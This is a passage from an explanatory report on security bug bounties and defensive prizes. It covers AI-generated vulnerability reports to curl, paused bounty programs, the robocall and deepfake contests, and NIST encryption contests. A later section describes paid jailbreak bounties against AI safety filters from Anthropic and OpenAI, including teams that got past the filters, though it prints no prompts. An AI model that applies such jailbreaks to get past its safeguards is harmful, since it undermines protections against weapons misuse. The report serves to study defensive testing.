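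Ozment also pointed out that such models assume people keep searching in much the same way. A new technique can suddenly expose flaws that nobody could find before. AI is such a technique, so a program that seemed to be running out of flaws in 2006 or 2020 may still have plenty for AI to find.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Ozment found that Microsoft credited more than one finder for just under 8% of the flaws in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Two larger studies followed in 2017.

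Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND studied a collection of zero-days from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, other people had discovered 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Zero-days lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. RAND could count a second discovery only if it became known, so the figures leave out discoveries that attackers kept secret.

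Herr and colleagues examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that at least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first. The rates for Chrome and Firefox are lower than in the first version of the study, which had wrongly counted some duplicates generated by Google's testing software.

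These studies' results don't necessarily conflict, because RAND studied flaws that somebody had kept secret, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the software's makers. Neither study could directly measure how often an attacker finds a flaw that a bounty hunter has also found, which is the number required to apply Rescorla's rule.

All of these figures also predate AI models that can find vulnerabilities, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable estimate from 2025 or 2026. But there are signs that the rate has risen:

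- Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reports that curl now easily gets very detailed duplicates, and that almost every security report uses AI to some degree.
- In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 findings at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, remarks that somebody else would probably have found them otherwise.
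- Whenever curl publishes a fix, many people use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

A higher rediscovery rate can strengthen or weaken the case for bounties, depending on who rediscovers the flaws. If attackers are more likely to find the same flaws, each repair is worth more. If other defenders are, each bounty adds less, because somebody would soon have reported the flaw anyway. When both happen, it becomes more important to repair flaws quickly and less important to pay people to find them.

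### What happened when curl stopped paying

Over almost seven years, curl's bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, or at least $1,150 for each. Stenberg is proud of the program and believes it directly improved curl. But the rewards were only part of the cost, because each report also had to be checked. In the early years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were. If checking a report takes three hours, the checking time per confirmed vulnerability rose from under 20 hours to over 60. At $50 an hour, checking would have gone from under $1,000 per vulnerability to over $3,000, far more than the average reward.

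curl's bounty ended on January 31, 2026. Stenberg blamed worthless AI reports, worse reports from people, and reporters who argued that their finding was critical but wouldn't help fix it. curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so although submissions fell sharply in February, it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to ending the payments.

In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. The worthless reports did not come back, but many good ones arrived. heise's *Due to AI* gives Stenberg's figures for April, when curl received twice as many reports as in 2025 and 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024.

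By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as in all the years of its bounty. Anyone who reported a flaw after January had no prospect of payment. This is strong evidence that curl no longer needs a bounty to attract reports. The bounty may still have been worth paying in 2019, when searching for flaws took much more skilled work. Finding a flaw in curl also helps a researcher's reputation because curl is famous, so a little-known library might still get few reports without a reward.

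The 81 flaws also show that years of bounties had left many flaws unfound, though perhaps few serious ones. Before October 2026, curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. A third was published that month, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, credits Anthropic with finding it. So AI has found a serious flaw in curl, but most of the flaws it finds there are minor.

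Some of the minor flaws may not be worth fixing urgently. Stenberg writes that AI models try strange combinations of curl's options, which no real application is likely to use, until something unexpected happens. Publishing such a flaw protects almost nobody but makes every curl user deal with the announcement. The maintainers can't ignore it, because CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities, has an appeals process, and somebody else will list a real vulnerability if curl refuses to.

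### Bad reports and too many good ones

Several other programs stopped or reduced payments in 2026:

| Program | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Ended its bounty in January | Worthless reports |
| Internet Bug Bounty | Paused new submissions in March | More findings than projects could repair |
| Nextcloud | Suspended payments in April | Illegitimate AI-generated reports |
| GitHub | Cut public rewards in July | A growing queue and low-effort reports |
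| Google's open-source program | Stopped taking reports of product flaws in October | Automated reports, mostly invalid |

The Internet Bug Bounty, funded by leading software companies, paid curl's rewards for many years. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the program had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne, which runs the program, said that AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them. Node.js, which runs JavaScript code, then paused its own bounty because it had lost the program's funding.

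Press accounts often treat these closures as one story about AI spam, and some exaggerate what the programs did. Google asked for stronger proof in some cases and dropped rewards for certain less important flaws, as Keverenge (2026) explains in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) and Privacy Guides both wrongly reported that Google had stopped accepting AI-generated reports in March.

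A good filter could remove worthless reports, but an excess of valid ones needs a different remedy, because even a perfect filter would pass them all on to the maintainers.

HackerOne's figures suggest that both problems are growing. Rice's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* reports 46,947 submissions across the platform in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. The valid share stayed at about 25%, which implies that valid reports rose from roughly 6,700 to 11,700 and invalid ones from 20,000 to 35,200. High and critical flaws rose from 26–28% of valid findings to 32%, so their number roughly doubled. HackerOne earns money from handling reports and has an interest in stressing how many are real, but these figures fit curl's experience.

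A large third group of reports describes real programming mistakes that have little or no effect on security. About 43% of curl's reports earlier in 2026 were of this kind. In March, Google described similar reports of faulty code that no attacker could reach. These bugs may deserve fixing, but reports of them shouldn't displace urgent security work or earn a security reward.

When Google announced the pause in October, it blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The pause covers flaws in software such as the programming language Go. Google still takes reports about the supply chain (how it builds and distributes the software) and has promised an update in early 2027. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, says that Google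 is also overwhelmed by real flaws that AI has found, and that this is affecting Android's security fixes. Google has not given that as a reason for the pause.

Bug bounties continue overall. Google paid a record $17.1 million across its programs in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Wordfence (2026), which protects WordPress websites, received 1,718 submissions in March, and its staff checked them before passing valid ones to the software's makers. A bounty seems easier to sustain when the sponsor also pays people to check the reports, although Google's freeze shows that even a rich sponsor can fall behind.

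Curl's maintainers are now overloaded mainly by real bugs. The project's October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and the maintainers had to prepare another 55 patches for older versions still in use. Soon afterwards, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reported about ten new submissions a day. On December 5 the project had 19 more vulnerabilities waiting for publication. Anthropic had just sent another 25 findings, which the maintainers put aside until after the next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

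### Filtering out bad reports

One proposal is to require a deposit with each report and keep it if the report is invalid. Suppose an AI user can send reports at almost no cost, and 5% of them earn $1,000. Each report brings in $50 on average, so it makes sense to send as many as possible. With a $60 deposit, the user would lose an average of $7 per report, while a careful researcher who is right half the time would still make an average of $470.

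Deposits look better in calculations, but there is little evidence from practice. Stenberg decided against an entry fee because handling international payments, refunds and complaints would create more work, and the fee would keep out some people with real findings. Dropping the reward was simpler. It also removes the incentive to send worthless reports, though it may discourage good researchers too.

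Rewards alone don't explain the flood of worthless reports to curl. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails. Over the year before curl ended its bounty, reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to the others stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg doesn't know why curl suffered more.

Reputation limits are more common. On HackerOne, a program can require a minimum "signal", a score based on how good a researcher's earlier reports were. GitHub (2026) introduced such a requirement in July, but lets people below the threshold send up to four reports to establish a record. It also created a permanent invitation-only program with much higher rewards:

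| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for GitHub's VIP tier with one critical finding, two high-severity, four medium or seven low. VIP researchers earn three to four times as much for the same finding, which encourages people to protect a good record. But a newcomer who discovers a serious flaw earns much less than before, because public rewards fell by at least half at every level, according to calculations in The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

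GitHub has not published results from the new system. HackerOne's reputation system and other settings did not block enough bad reports for curl to keep its bounty. Such limits also do nothing about an excess of valid findings. Anthropic has an excellent record at curl, where it found the year's most serious flaw, but it can still send more findings in one email than the team can handle in a week.

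Stricter proof requirements have a similar weakness. Google asked for stronger evidence in March, which may have helped, but it still had to freeze part of its program in October. An AI tool can also produce a working demonstration of a bug that has no practical effect on security.

### Can AI do the triage?

Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI have also contributed $12.5 million for tools to sort the reports and related help for open-source maintainers, according to daily.dev, a site that summarizes articles for programmers. OpenSSF and a related project, Alpha-Omega, manage the money.

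The 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner give some idea of what AI can do here, although the scanner's main job is to find flaws. It had labeled all 45 as vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a patch that would have created the flaw | 1 |

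Of the 45 findings, 41 described real problems, which is far better than the worthless reports of 2025. But for every finding the maintainers classified as a vulnerability, the scanner had classified nine. Part of the gap exists because curl recently raised its standard for low-severity flaws. AI may therefore be much better at filtering out invented bugs than at judging which real bugs matter to a particular project's users. The AI Cyber Challenge had a related problem with crashes that fell outside a project's threat model.

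The reports were also very long. Stenberg finds people's reports easier to use because they are shorter. An AI tool that reduced each long report to a paragraph and a small test might save maintainers time, even if it made no decisions.

### Paying for repairs

If repair is the bottleneck, a sponsor could pay for fixes instead of reports of flaws. Google has started to do this in part. Its Patch Rewards Program pays for security improvements to open-source projects, and ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* reports that Google now gives extra consideration to bounty reports that suggest a fix.

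But someone still has to review each patch. Some of the patches in Anthropic's batch were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still unresolved when Stenberg described the results. Paying for every submitted patch could flood maintainers with bad patches instead of reports.

Since October 26, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can comment or propose a fix. The change is a test of what happens when more people can help. Stenberg acknowledges that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have a patch, so the project still handles serious flaws privately.

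By November 21, more than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, a record, and many used AI, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. The trend started before the new policy, but Stenberg thinks the public reports give newcomers more places to begin. He now spends more of his time reviewing their work. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time because the quality of AI-assisted changes varied. None of these volunteers needed a bounty for patches, but the project lacks experienced people who can decide which patches are safe.

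Payments for repair are therefore likely to help most when they cover the maintainer's time as well as the patch. Under the Internet Bug Bounty's overall split, a $1,000 reward would give the finder $800 and put $200 toward repair. If the repair takes ten hours, that is $20 an hour. Reversing the split would raise it to $80. The finder would earn less, but curl's experience in 2026 suggests that popular projects would still receive plenty of reports.

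Even then, paying for each repair would not quickly produce new maintainers who know the code. Stenberg would prefer that companies buy support contracts, so that curl could employ more developers. In July 2026 the project gave them a strong reason to do so by accepting vulnerability reports only from paying customers for a month, but no new customers signed up. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and no emergency followed, though Stenberg couldn't yet rule out that attackers had benefited.

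## What have defensive prizes produced outside software repair?

Sponsors have run contests for defenses against phone fraud and faked videos, for encryption methods, and for ways past the safeguards on AI models. Defenses against fraud and faked videos can stop working whenever criminals change their methods, so it is harder to choose a lasting winner than in software repair, where a patch keeps working until somebody changes the code around it.

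### A $50,000 prize against robocalls

In October 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, offered $50,000 for the best way to block illegal prerecorded phone calls, known as robocalls. Under the official rules (FTC, 2012), entrants submitted a proposal of at most 15 pages and didn't need a finished product. Only individuals, teams and organizations with fewer than ten employees could win money. Half of the score depended on whether the idea would work, a quarter on ease of use and a quarter on whether it could be rolled out.

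Several rules suited a defensive contest. Judges gave more weight to ideas that could work immediately, so a plan that required every phone company in the world to change its equipment would have scored badly. Entrants had to consider how robocallers might adapt. The FTC kept the full proposals confidential, which kept robocallers from using them to evade the defenses. Entrants kept their rights and could charge for the product.

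The contest drew nearly 800 entries. According to the FTC, Serdar Danis and Aaron Foss tied and received $25,000 each. Two Google engineers won an award for large organizations, which carried no cash prize. All three proposals were designed to identify unwanted callers automatically and filter them out.

Foss's service, Nomorobo, uses simultaneous ringing, which sends each incoming call to a second line as well as the customer's phone. A computer on the second line recognizes robocalls and hangs up on them before they get through. Consumers could get Nomorobo by October 2013, six months after the award, and it had blocked over 287 million calls by 2017, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2017). Nomorobo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the service blocked 86 million robocalls in 2025, about 13 million of them attempted scams.

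The prize probably caused this product, or at least sped up its development. The rules excluded anything already available to the public unless it had significant new features, and Nomorobo dates its founding to 2013. But Danis and Google had similar ideas, so somebody else might have built such a filter before long. In its 2017 report, the FTC names no other winner of the first contest whose product had reached the market.

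The FTC held three more robocall contests in 2014 and 2015. One paid $17,000 to five winners for improving honeypots, phone lines set up only to attract and record unwanted calls. Another awarded $25,000 to RoboKiller, which recognizes robocalls by the sound of the recording, and $10,500 to a runner-up. RoboKiller also became a commercial app.

It is much less clear that the contests reduced robocalls overall. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026) estimates the national total from calls to users of YouMail's blocking app. At February's rate, Nomorobo blocks about 0.2% of that total over a year, though the total includes some wanted calls, such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the FTC rose from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to more than 375,000 a month in 2017, four years after Nomorobo appeared, then fell until 2024. The FTC attributes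 the lower level mainly to law enforcement, including action against internet phone companies that carry illegal calls.

All major US phone companies now offer call blocking to at least some customers. The FTC believes its contests contributed, which is plausible, but the companies also faced pressure from customers and regulators.

Robocallers have adapted, as the rules anticipated. Nomorobo found that 74% of them displayed a false number with the recipient's own area code in 2025, almost twice the rate of earlier years. A list of known bad numbers is less useful when callers keep changing the number they show. The share of scams among calls to Nomorobo's honeypot fell from over 20% in 2024 to about 15%, partly, the company thinks, because fraudsters are moving to text messages. Nomorobo now filters those too, and uses 300,000 phone lines to follow new tactics. It could keep making updates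 for more than a decade because it had a service to sell and didn't have to rely on the FTC's $25,000.

### Did the voice-cloning winners reach the public?

In 2024 the FTC announced the winners of a contest against voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's voice. Scammers have used cloned voices to pose as business executives and ask for money. The FTC calls the contest exploratory, and it accepted policies and procedures as well as products. Three small teams split $35,000:

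- OmniSpeech's AI Detect looks for subtle differences between real and synthetic speech.
- DeFake, from a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, adds distortions to a recording that people can't hear but that make the voice harder to clone.
- OriginStory uses sensors to confirm that a living person is speaking and marks the recording accordingly.

Pindrop, a larger security company, received an unpaid award for software that checks calls in two-second pieces.

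At least two of the four have reached the public. AI Detect became available in Zoom's app marketplace in early 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *OmniSpeech Launches Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection* (2026). During a video call, it shows green for a voice that is probably human, red for a fake and yellow when the result is uncertain. The university doesn't report how often the tool is wrong. Pindrop's detector is also available on Zoom, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service*.

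OriginStory needs new hardware, so it is further from use. Its prototype combines a microphone with a radar sensor that picks up breathing, heartbeat and the movement of the vocal folds. The team developed its methods with recordings from about 100 people. *Proving what’s authentic for the human ear* (Ibrahim and Berisha, May 2026) described the hardware as still in development. Berisha is one of its inventors.

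There is little reason to credit the FTC's money for the two products on Zoom. Pindrop won no money. OmniSpeech had existed since 2014, and an equal share of the $35,000 would have been less than $12,000, enough for only a few weeks of engineering. Recognition from the FTC may have helped OmniSpeech attract customers or investors, as medals helped makers of farm machinery, but nobody has measured that.

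### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

A deepfake is a video, image or recording that AI has made or altered to look or sound real. In September 2019, Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities announced a contest with $1 million in prizes for detecting deepfake videos. At the time, most deepfakes were face swaps, in which software replaces one person's face in a video with another's.

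Deepfake detectors need many examples to learn from, and those were scarce. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors and used eight methods to make more than 100,000 face-swapped clips. Most of the fakes came from one method, similar to the free software that people used to make deepfakes. It produced a small image of the new face, which Facebook then blended into the original frame.

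Entrants trained their detectors on these clips and tested the detectors as often as the rules allowed on a public set of 4,000 videos. A leaderboard showed the results. The prizes depended on a separate set of 10,000 videos that entrants never saw. This hidden set included real and fake videos from the internet and kinds of alteration absent from the public set.

Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models. The best accuracy on the public set was 82.56%. The winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on the public set and reached only 65.18% on the hidden set. The second-place model had ranked 37th on the public set.

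Such large changes in rank suggest that many entrants had fitted their models too closely to the public videos. With thousands of attempts and a visible score, a team can keep changes that help only on those clips. The hidden set was also harder, so scores would have fallen somewhat anyway. A sponsor that relied on the public leaderboard would have overestimated the technology and paid a different winner.

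The winning margin was small. Entrants gave a probability that each video was fake, and the organizers ranked them by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most. Calling a real video 95% likely to be fake carries a penalty of 3.0, compared with 0.9 for calling it 60% likely. Answering 50% every time gives an average of 0.69. Seferbekov averaged 0.428 and the fifth-placed team 0.437. The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace* gives the top prize as $500,000.

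Synced (2020) reports that the organizers disqualified the apparent winner. Many participants, including Seferbekov, had complained that the rules on outside training data were unclear. Such data could raise a team's score, so the unclear rules could determine who won the prize money.

The contest did focus a lot of work on the problem. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, told Engadget that the first entries were about 50% accurate, no better than chance, and that accuracy on the public set rose to 82% within months. But some of that rise reflects the same fitting to the public videos.

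Facebook had no immediate plan to use the winning models on its site. It was developing its own detector, which it kept secret so that people making fakes couldn't study it. Schroepfer expected the contest to help improve that detector. The winners were to release their code, and IQT Labs planned to include top entries in a tool called FakeFinder, according to Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias's *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*. The contest's most lasting product was probably its collection of videos, which researchers still use as a benchmark.

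Even 82% accuracy would have been too low for a large website. Suppose people upload a million videos, of which 1,000 are fake, and a detector correctly classifies 82% of each kind. It catches 820 fakes but also flags 179,820 real videos, about 219 for every fake it catches. Such a detector could still help a journalist who already suspects a particular video.

### Why detectors age

A detector learns whatever distinguishes the fakes in its training data from the real videos. In 2020, that could include a faint seam around a pasted face, or a face slightly blurrier than its surroundings. A newer generator that creates the whole scene at once leaves no seam, so a detector that relied on seams has nothing to find.

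The tricks people use to spot fakes also become outdated. In Arizona State University's *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*, Visar Berisha of OriginStory recalls a job interviewer who exposed a fake applicant by asking them to wave a hand in front of their face, which made the software fail. Berisha says the trick no longer worked two months later. Berisha's approach is to confirm that a person is present, which should depend less on what generators can do, but it requires new equipment and doesn't help with existing recordings.

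In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) measured how badly detectors do on fakes from new generators. They collected 271 real videos of one person speaking and made 2,420 matching fakes with seven of these generators. They then ran nine published detectors, all trained on a face-manipulation dataset from 2019. The table gives results for four of the detectors. Each figure is the chance that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing gives 50%.

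| Detector | Face swaps and talking faces | New, fully generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3% | 63.1% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% |

GenD-PE did best of the nine detectors on the new videos. Shykula and colleagues compared two detectors on videos from commercial and open-source generators, and both did worse on the commercial ones. DFD-FCG scored 34.5% on the commercial videos, which means it usually gave the real video a higher fake score than the fake video.

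People did little better, recognizing 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with about 70% to 75% of the fakes in two other recent collections. The clips lasted only five seconds and had no sound, so people might do better with a full video. The detectors might also improve with newer training data. The results show that an old detector can't be trusted to catch fakes from new generators, but they don't show that detection is impossible.

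### Detection contests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers increasingly test deepfake detectors on fakes that people have actually shared, such as those in Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of material that circulated on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy on this collection. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung give 82% for the best commercial system and 61% to 69% for three open-source ones. They raised the accuracy of one of the simple open-source methods to 81% by choosing better settings. Careful tuning can therefore matter as much as invention, and contests are quite good at producing it.

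A contest can also reward the wrong kind of progress. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that much of the apparent improvement in deepfake detection comes from shortcuts. For example, if the fake videos in a collection have a different resolution from the real ones, a detector can raise its score by using that difference, which doesn't help identify fakes elsewhere.

New contests try to prevent some of this. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes one with 337 participants and 57 final entries. The organizers tested whether detectors still worked on pictures that had lost quality, either by accident or through an attempt to hide a fake. Entrants didn't see the test set in advance and had 24 hours to process it without labels. This improves on a public leaderboard that allows months of attempts, but the test still covers only the fakes that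 exist when the organizers assemble it.

### Breaking encryption before anyone uses it

The most successful of these contests offered no prize money. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, asked for a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard, whose keys were so short that an attacker could try them all. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in under three days. Designers had to publish their entries in full and agree to let anyone use their design for free if it won.

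NIST accepted 15 designs and invited everyone, including rival designers, to attack them. Several failed quickly. Cryptographers found a weakness in one of them, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. By 1999, five finalists remained.

Nobody could break a complete finalist, so researchers attacked shortened versions. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses its shortest key. The best attacks of the time worked on up to seven rounds, which gave NIST a rough idea of its safety margin. Another finalist, Serpent, had a larger margin but ran more slowly in software. NIST chose Rijndael in 2000 for its combination of security and speed, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) a year later. Phones, wireless networks and much of the web now use it.

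NIST opened a similar contest in 2016 for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods computers use to agree on a secret key over the internet and the digital signatures that prove who sent a message. NIST accepted 69 entries for the first round.

The review was meant to expose weak candidates, and researchers broke two of them in 2022. In February, Ward Beullens published an attack on Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, that recovered a secret key in a weekend on a laptop. In early July, NIST moved SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, into a fourth round of review. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken it. Their program took about an hour on a single processor core to break the smallest proposed version, using a 1997 theorem that SIKE's designers had not known was relevant. Microsoft had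 also offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately weakened version of SIKE, which the new attack did in minutes.

These attacks helped defenders because hardly anyone used the designs yet. Publishing a flaw in a design so few people use causes almost no damage, so by Rescorla's rule it is worthwhile even if criminals would probably not have found the flaw for years. If browsers had adopted SIKE first, the same paper would have let attackers read any recorded traffic that relied on SIKE alone. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on some real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with conventional encryption so that a break in SIKE alone would not expose anyone.

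Entrants in NIST's contests also had good reasons to look for flaws in each other's designs. Breaking a rival's entry improved the chances of their own, and cryptographers earn a reputation by breaking well-known designs. DARPA's 2016 contest rewarded attacks on rivals too, but it produced automated tools that could find flaws in other programs. An attack on an entry such as SIKE is mostly useful against that design and its close relatives, so NIST's contests gave attackers much less that they could use elsewhere.

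SIKE survived more than four years in the contest before researchers broke it, so the lack of a known attack is only moderately reassuring. NIST allowed for this by choosing methods that rely on different kinds of mathematics. It published three standards in 2024, and in 2025 it selected HQC as a backup to ML-KEM, the main method for agreeing on keys. Major browsers already use ML-KEM, usually together with conventional encryption in case ML-KEM fails.

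Some of this research would have happened without NIST, since mathematicians were already studying encryption that resists quantum computers. The contests helped mainly by getting many experts to examine the same few designs before the world picked one. Software companies then had good reason to adopt the winner, because they wanted to sell to the US government and their products had to work with everybody else's.

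### Paying people to get past AI safeguards

AI companies try to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons. Some pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. A universal jailbreak, which works for a range of forbidden questions, is the most worrying kind because a person planning an attack would need help with many steps.

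Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of one such safeguard before its release. The safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, consists of filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, testers had to make a model answer all ten questions on a list in detail, and 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak. At $50 an hour, their work would have cost more than $150,000, so this was cheap testing for Anthropic, though it relied on people accepting a small chance of payment.

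However, the prototype was unsuitable for general use. BGR reports that it refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power. A bounty that pays only for jailbreaks doesn't measure whether a safeguard still allows harmless questions, so a useless filter that blocked everything would score perfectly.

Anthropic revised the system and opened a demonstration version to the public for about a week in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and that this time four teams passed every level, earning $55,000 in total. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and two used several separate ones. The revised version had to let more harmless questions through, and more people attacked it, so the two tests don't show whether the filters had become weaker.

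In May 2025 Anthropic tested another updated version of its filters, again before release, with rewards of up to $25,000, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It then made the filters part of the protections for its more capable models. Anthropic says these protections also include a continuing bounty and slower, more powerful filters that look for jailbreaks afterward. It exempts some users from the filters after checking their organizations. This is the clearest case outside NIST of a company using paid attacks to improve a defense before relying on it. But Anthropic also tested the filters itself, and it has not separated the changes prompted by the bounties from those it would have made anyway.

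OpenAI's programs have stricter conditions. *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 for the first team to get them using several jailbreaks. Participants needed OpenAI's approval, and a nondisclosure agreement covered everything they found. A month later, *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required testers to avoid triggering the model's moderation system. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions in April 2026 and kept the $25,000 reward.

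In July 2026 OpenAI made the program permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). A permanent program suits the problem better than a temporary one because each new model may respond differently to an old jailbreak.

The secrecy is reasonable, since a jailbreak for a model with millions of users is dangerous until the company fixes it. NIST could publish every attack because the designs weren't in use. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the safeguards are improving. The nondisclosure agreement covers findings as well as jailbreaks, so the public can see what OpenAI offers to pay but not how often testers succeed or what the company changes in response. A company could publish how many jailbreaks succeeded and how long they took to fix without revealing how they worked.

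People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and the company replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* says there is no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and proposes one for discussion. The fixed question lists in the biology programs partly avoid this problem, but someone still has to decide whether an answer is detailed enough to be dangerous.

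### A committed user and a stable test

Most of the results that people use today had a user or a seller waiting for them. NIST was going to set a standard, and Anthropic had its own models to protect. The FTC didn't promise to buy anything, but its robocall prize rewarded ideas that were ready to use, and Foss could sell the result to millions of phone customers. Facebook had plenty of videos to check, but it was building its own detector and hadn't promised to use the winner's. More prize money wouldn't have solved that problem, since Facebook's prizes were already worth 20 times as much as the FTC's, and NIST paid nothing.

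Tests that stay valid for years are less common. Breaking a cipher means much the same thing now as it did in 1997, even though attackers have better tools, so years of failed attacks on AES are useful evidence of its security. But a deepfake detector's score from 2020 is weak evidence that it can detect videos from a generator released in 2026. Robocallers change their methods too, and Nomorobo has lasted because it has the data and income to keep updating its filter. The Deepfake Detection Challenge paid its full $1 million for models that had passed a single round of testing. The same money could have funded ten contests of $100,000, each with videos from the latest generators.

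## Have competitions helped attackers?

A contest can give attackers four different things:

- A flaw. A contestant demonstrates a way to break into a product, and somebody uses it before the product's maker has fixed it. The danger mostly ends when users install the patch.
- A tool. If teams publish their software, attackers can download it too, and nobody can take it back.
- Proof that something is possible. A contest can persuade a rival government to pay for the same research, even if that government never sees the winning code.
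- Trained people. Contestants keep what they have learned, and some later work for military or intelligence agencies.

The evidence is strongest for flaws, because investigators can sometimes compare an attack with what a contestant demonstrated.

### The iPhone flaw from the Tianfu Cup

On November 17, 2018, Qixun Zhao, a researcher with the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, won $200,000 at the Tianfu Cup, a new hacking contest in the city of Chengdu. His attack, which he called Chaos, could take over an up-to-date iPhone when its owner visited a web page. Apple fixed the flaw 66 days after the contest, on January 22, 2019. By then, attackers had used it against Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority in western China.

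The public learned this in stages:

1. Google's threat analysts found a small number of hacked websites that attacked every iPhone whose owner visited them. The sites installed spyware that could copy messages and photos and follow the phone's location. Beer (2019), a member of Google's flaw-finding team Project Zero, reported that the attackers had used five separate methods.
2. Beer (2019), in *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 5*, showed that one of the five relied on the flaw that had won at the Tianfu Cup.
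3. TechCrunch soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that the sites targeted Uyghurs.
4. In May 2021, MIT Technology Review reported that the US government had concluded that the attackers used Chaos and had quietly told Apple. According to Threatpost, which summarizes that article, Apple had already reached the same conclusion.

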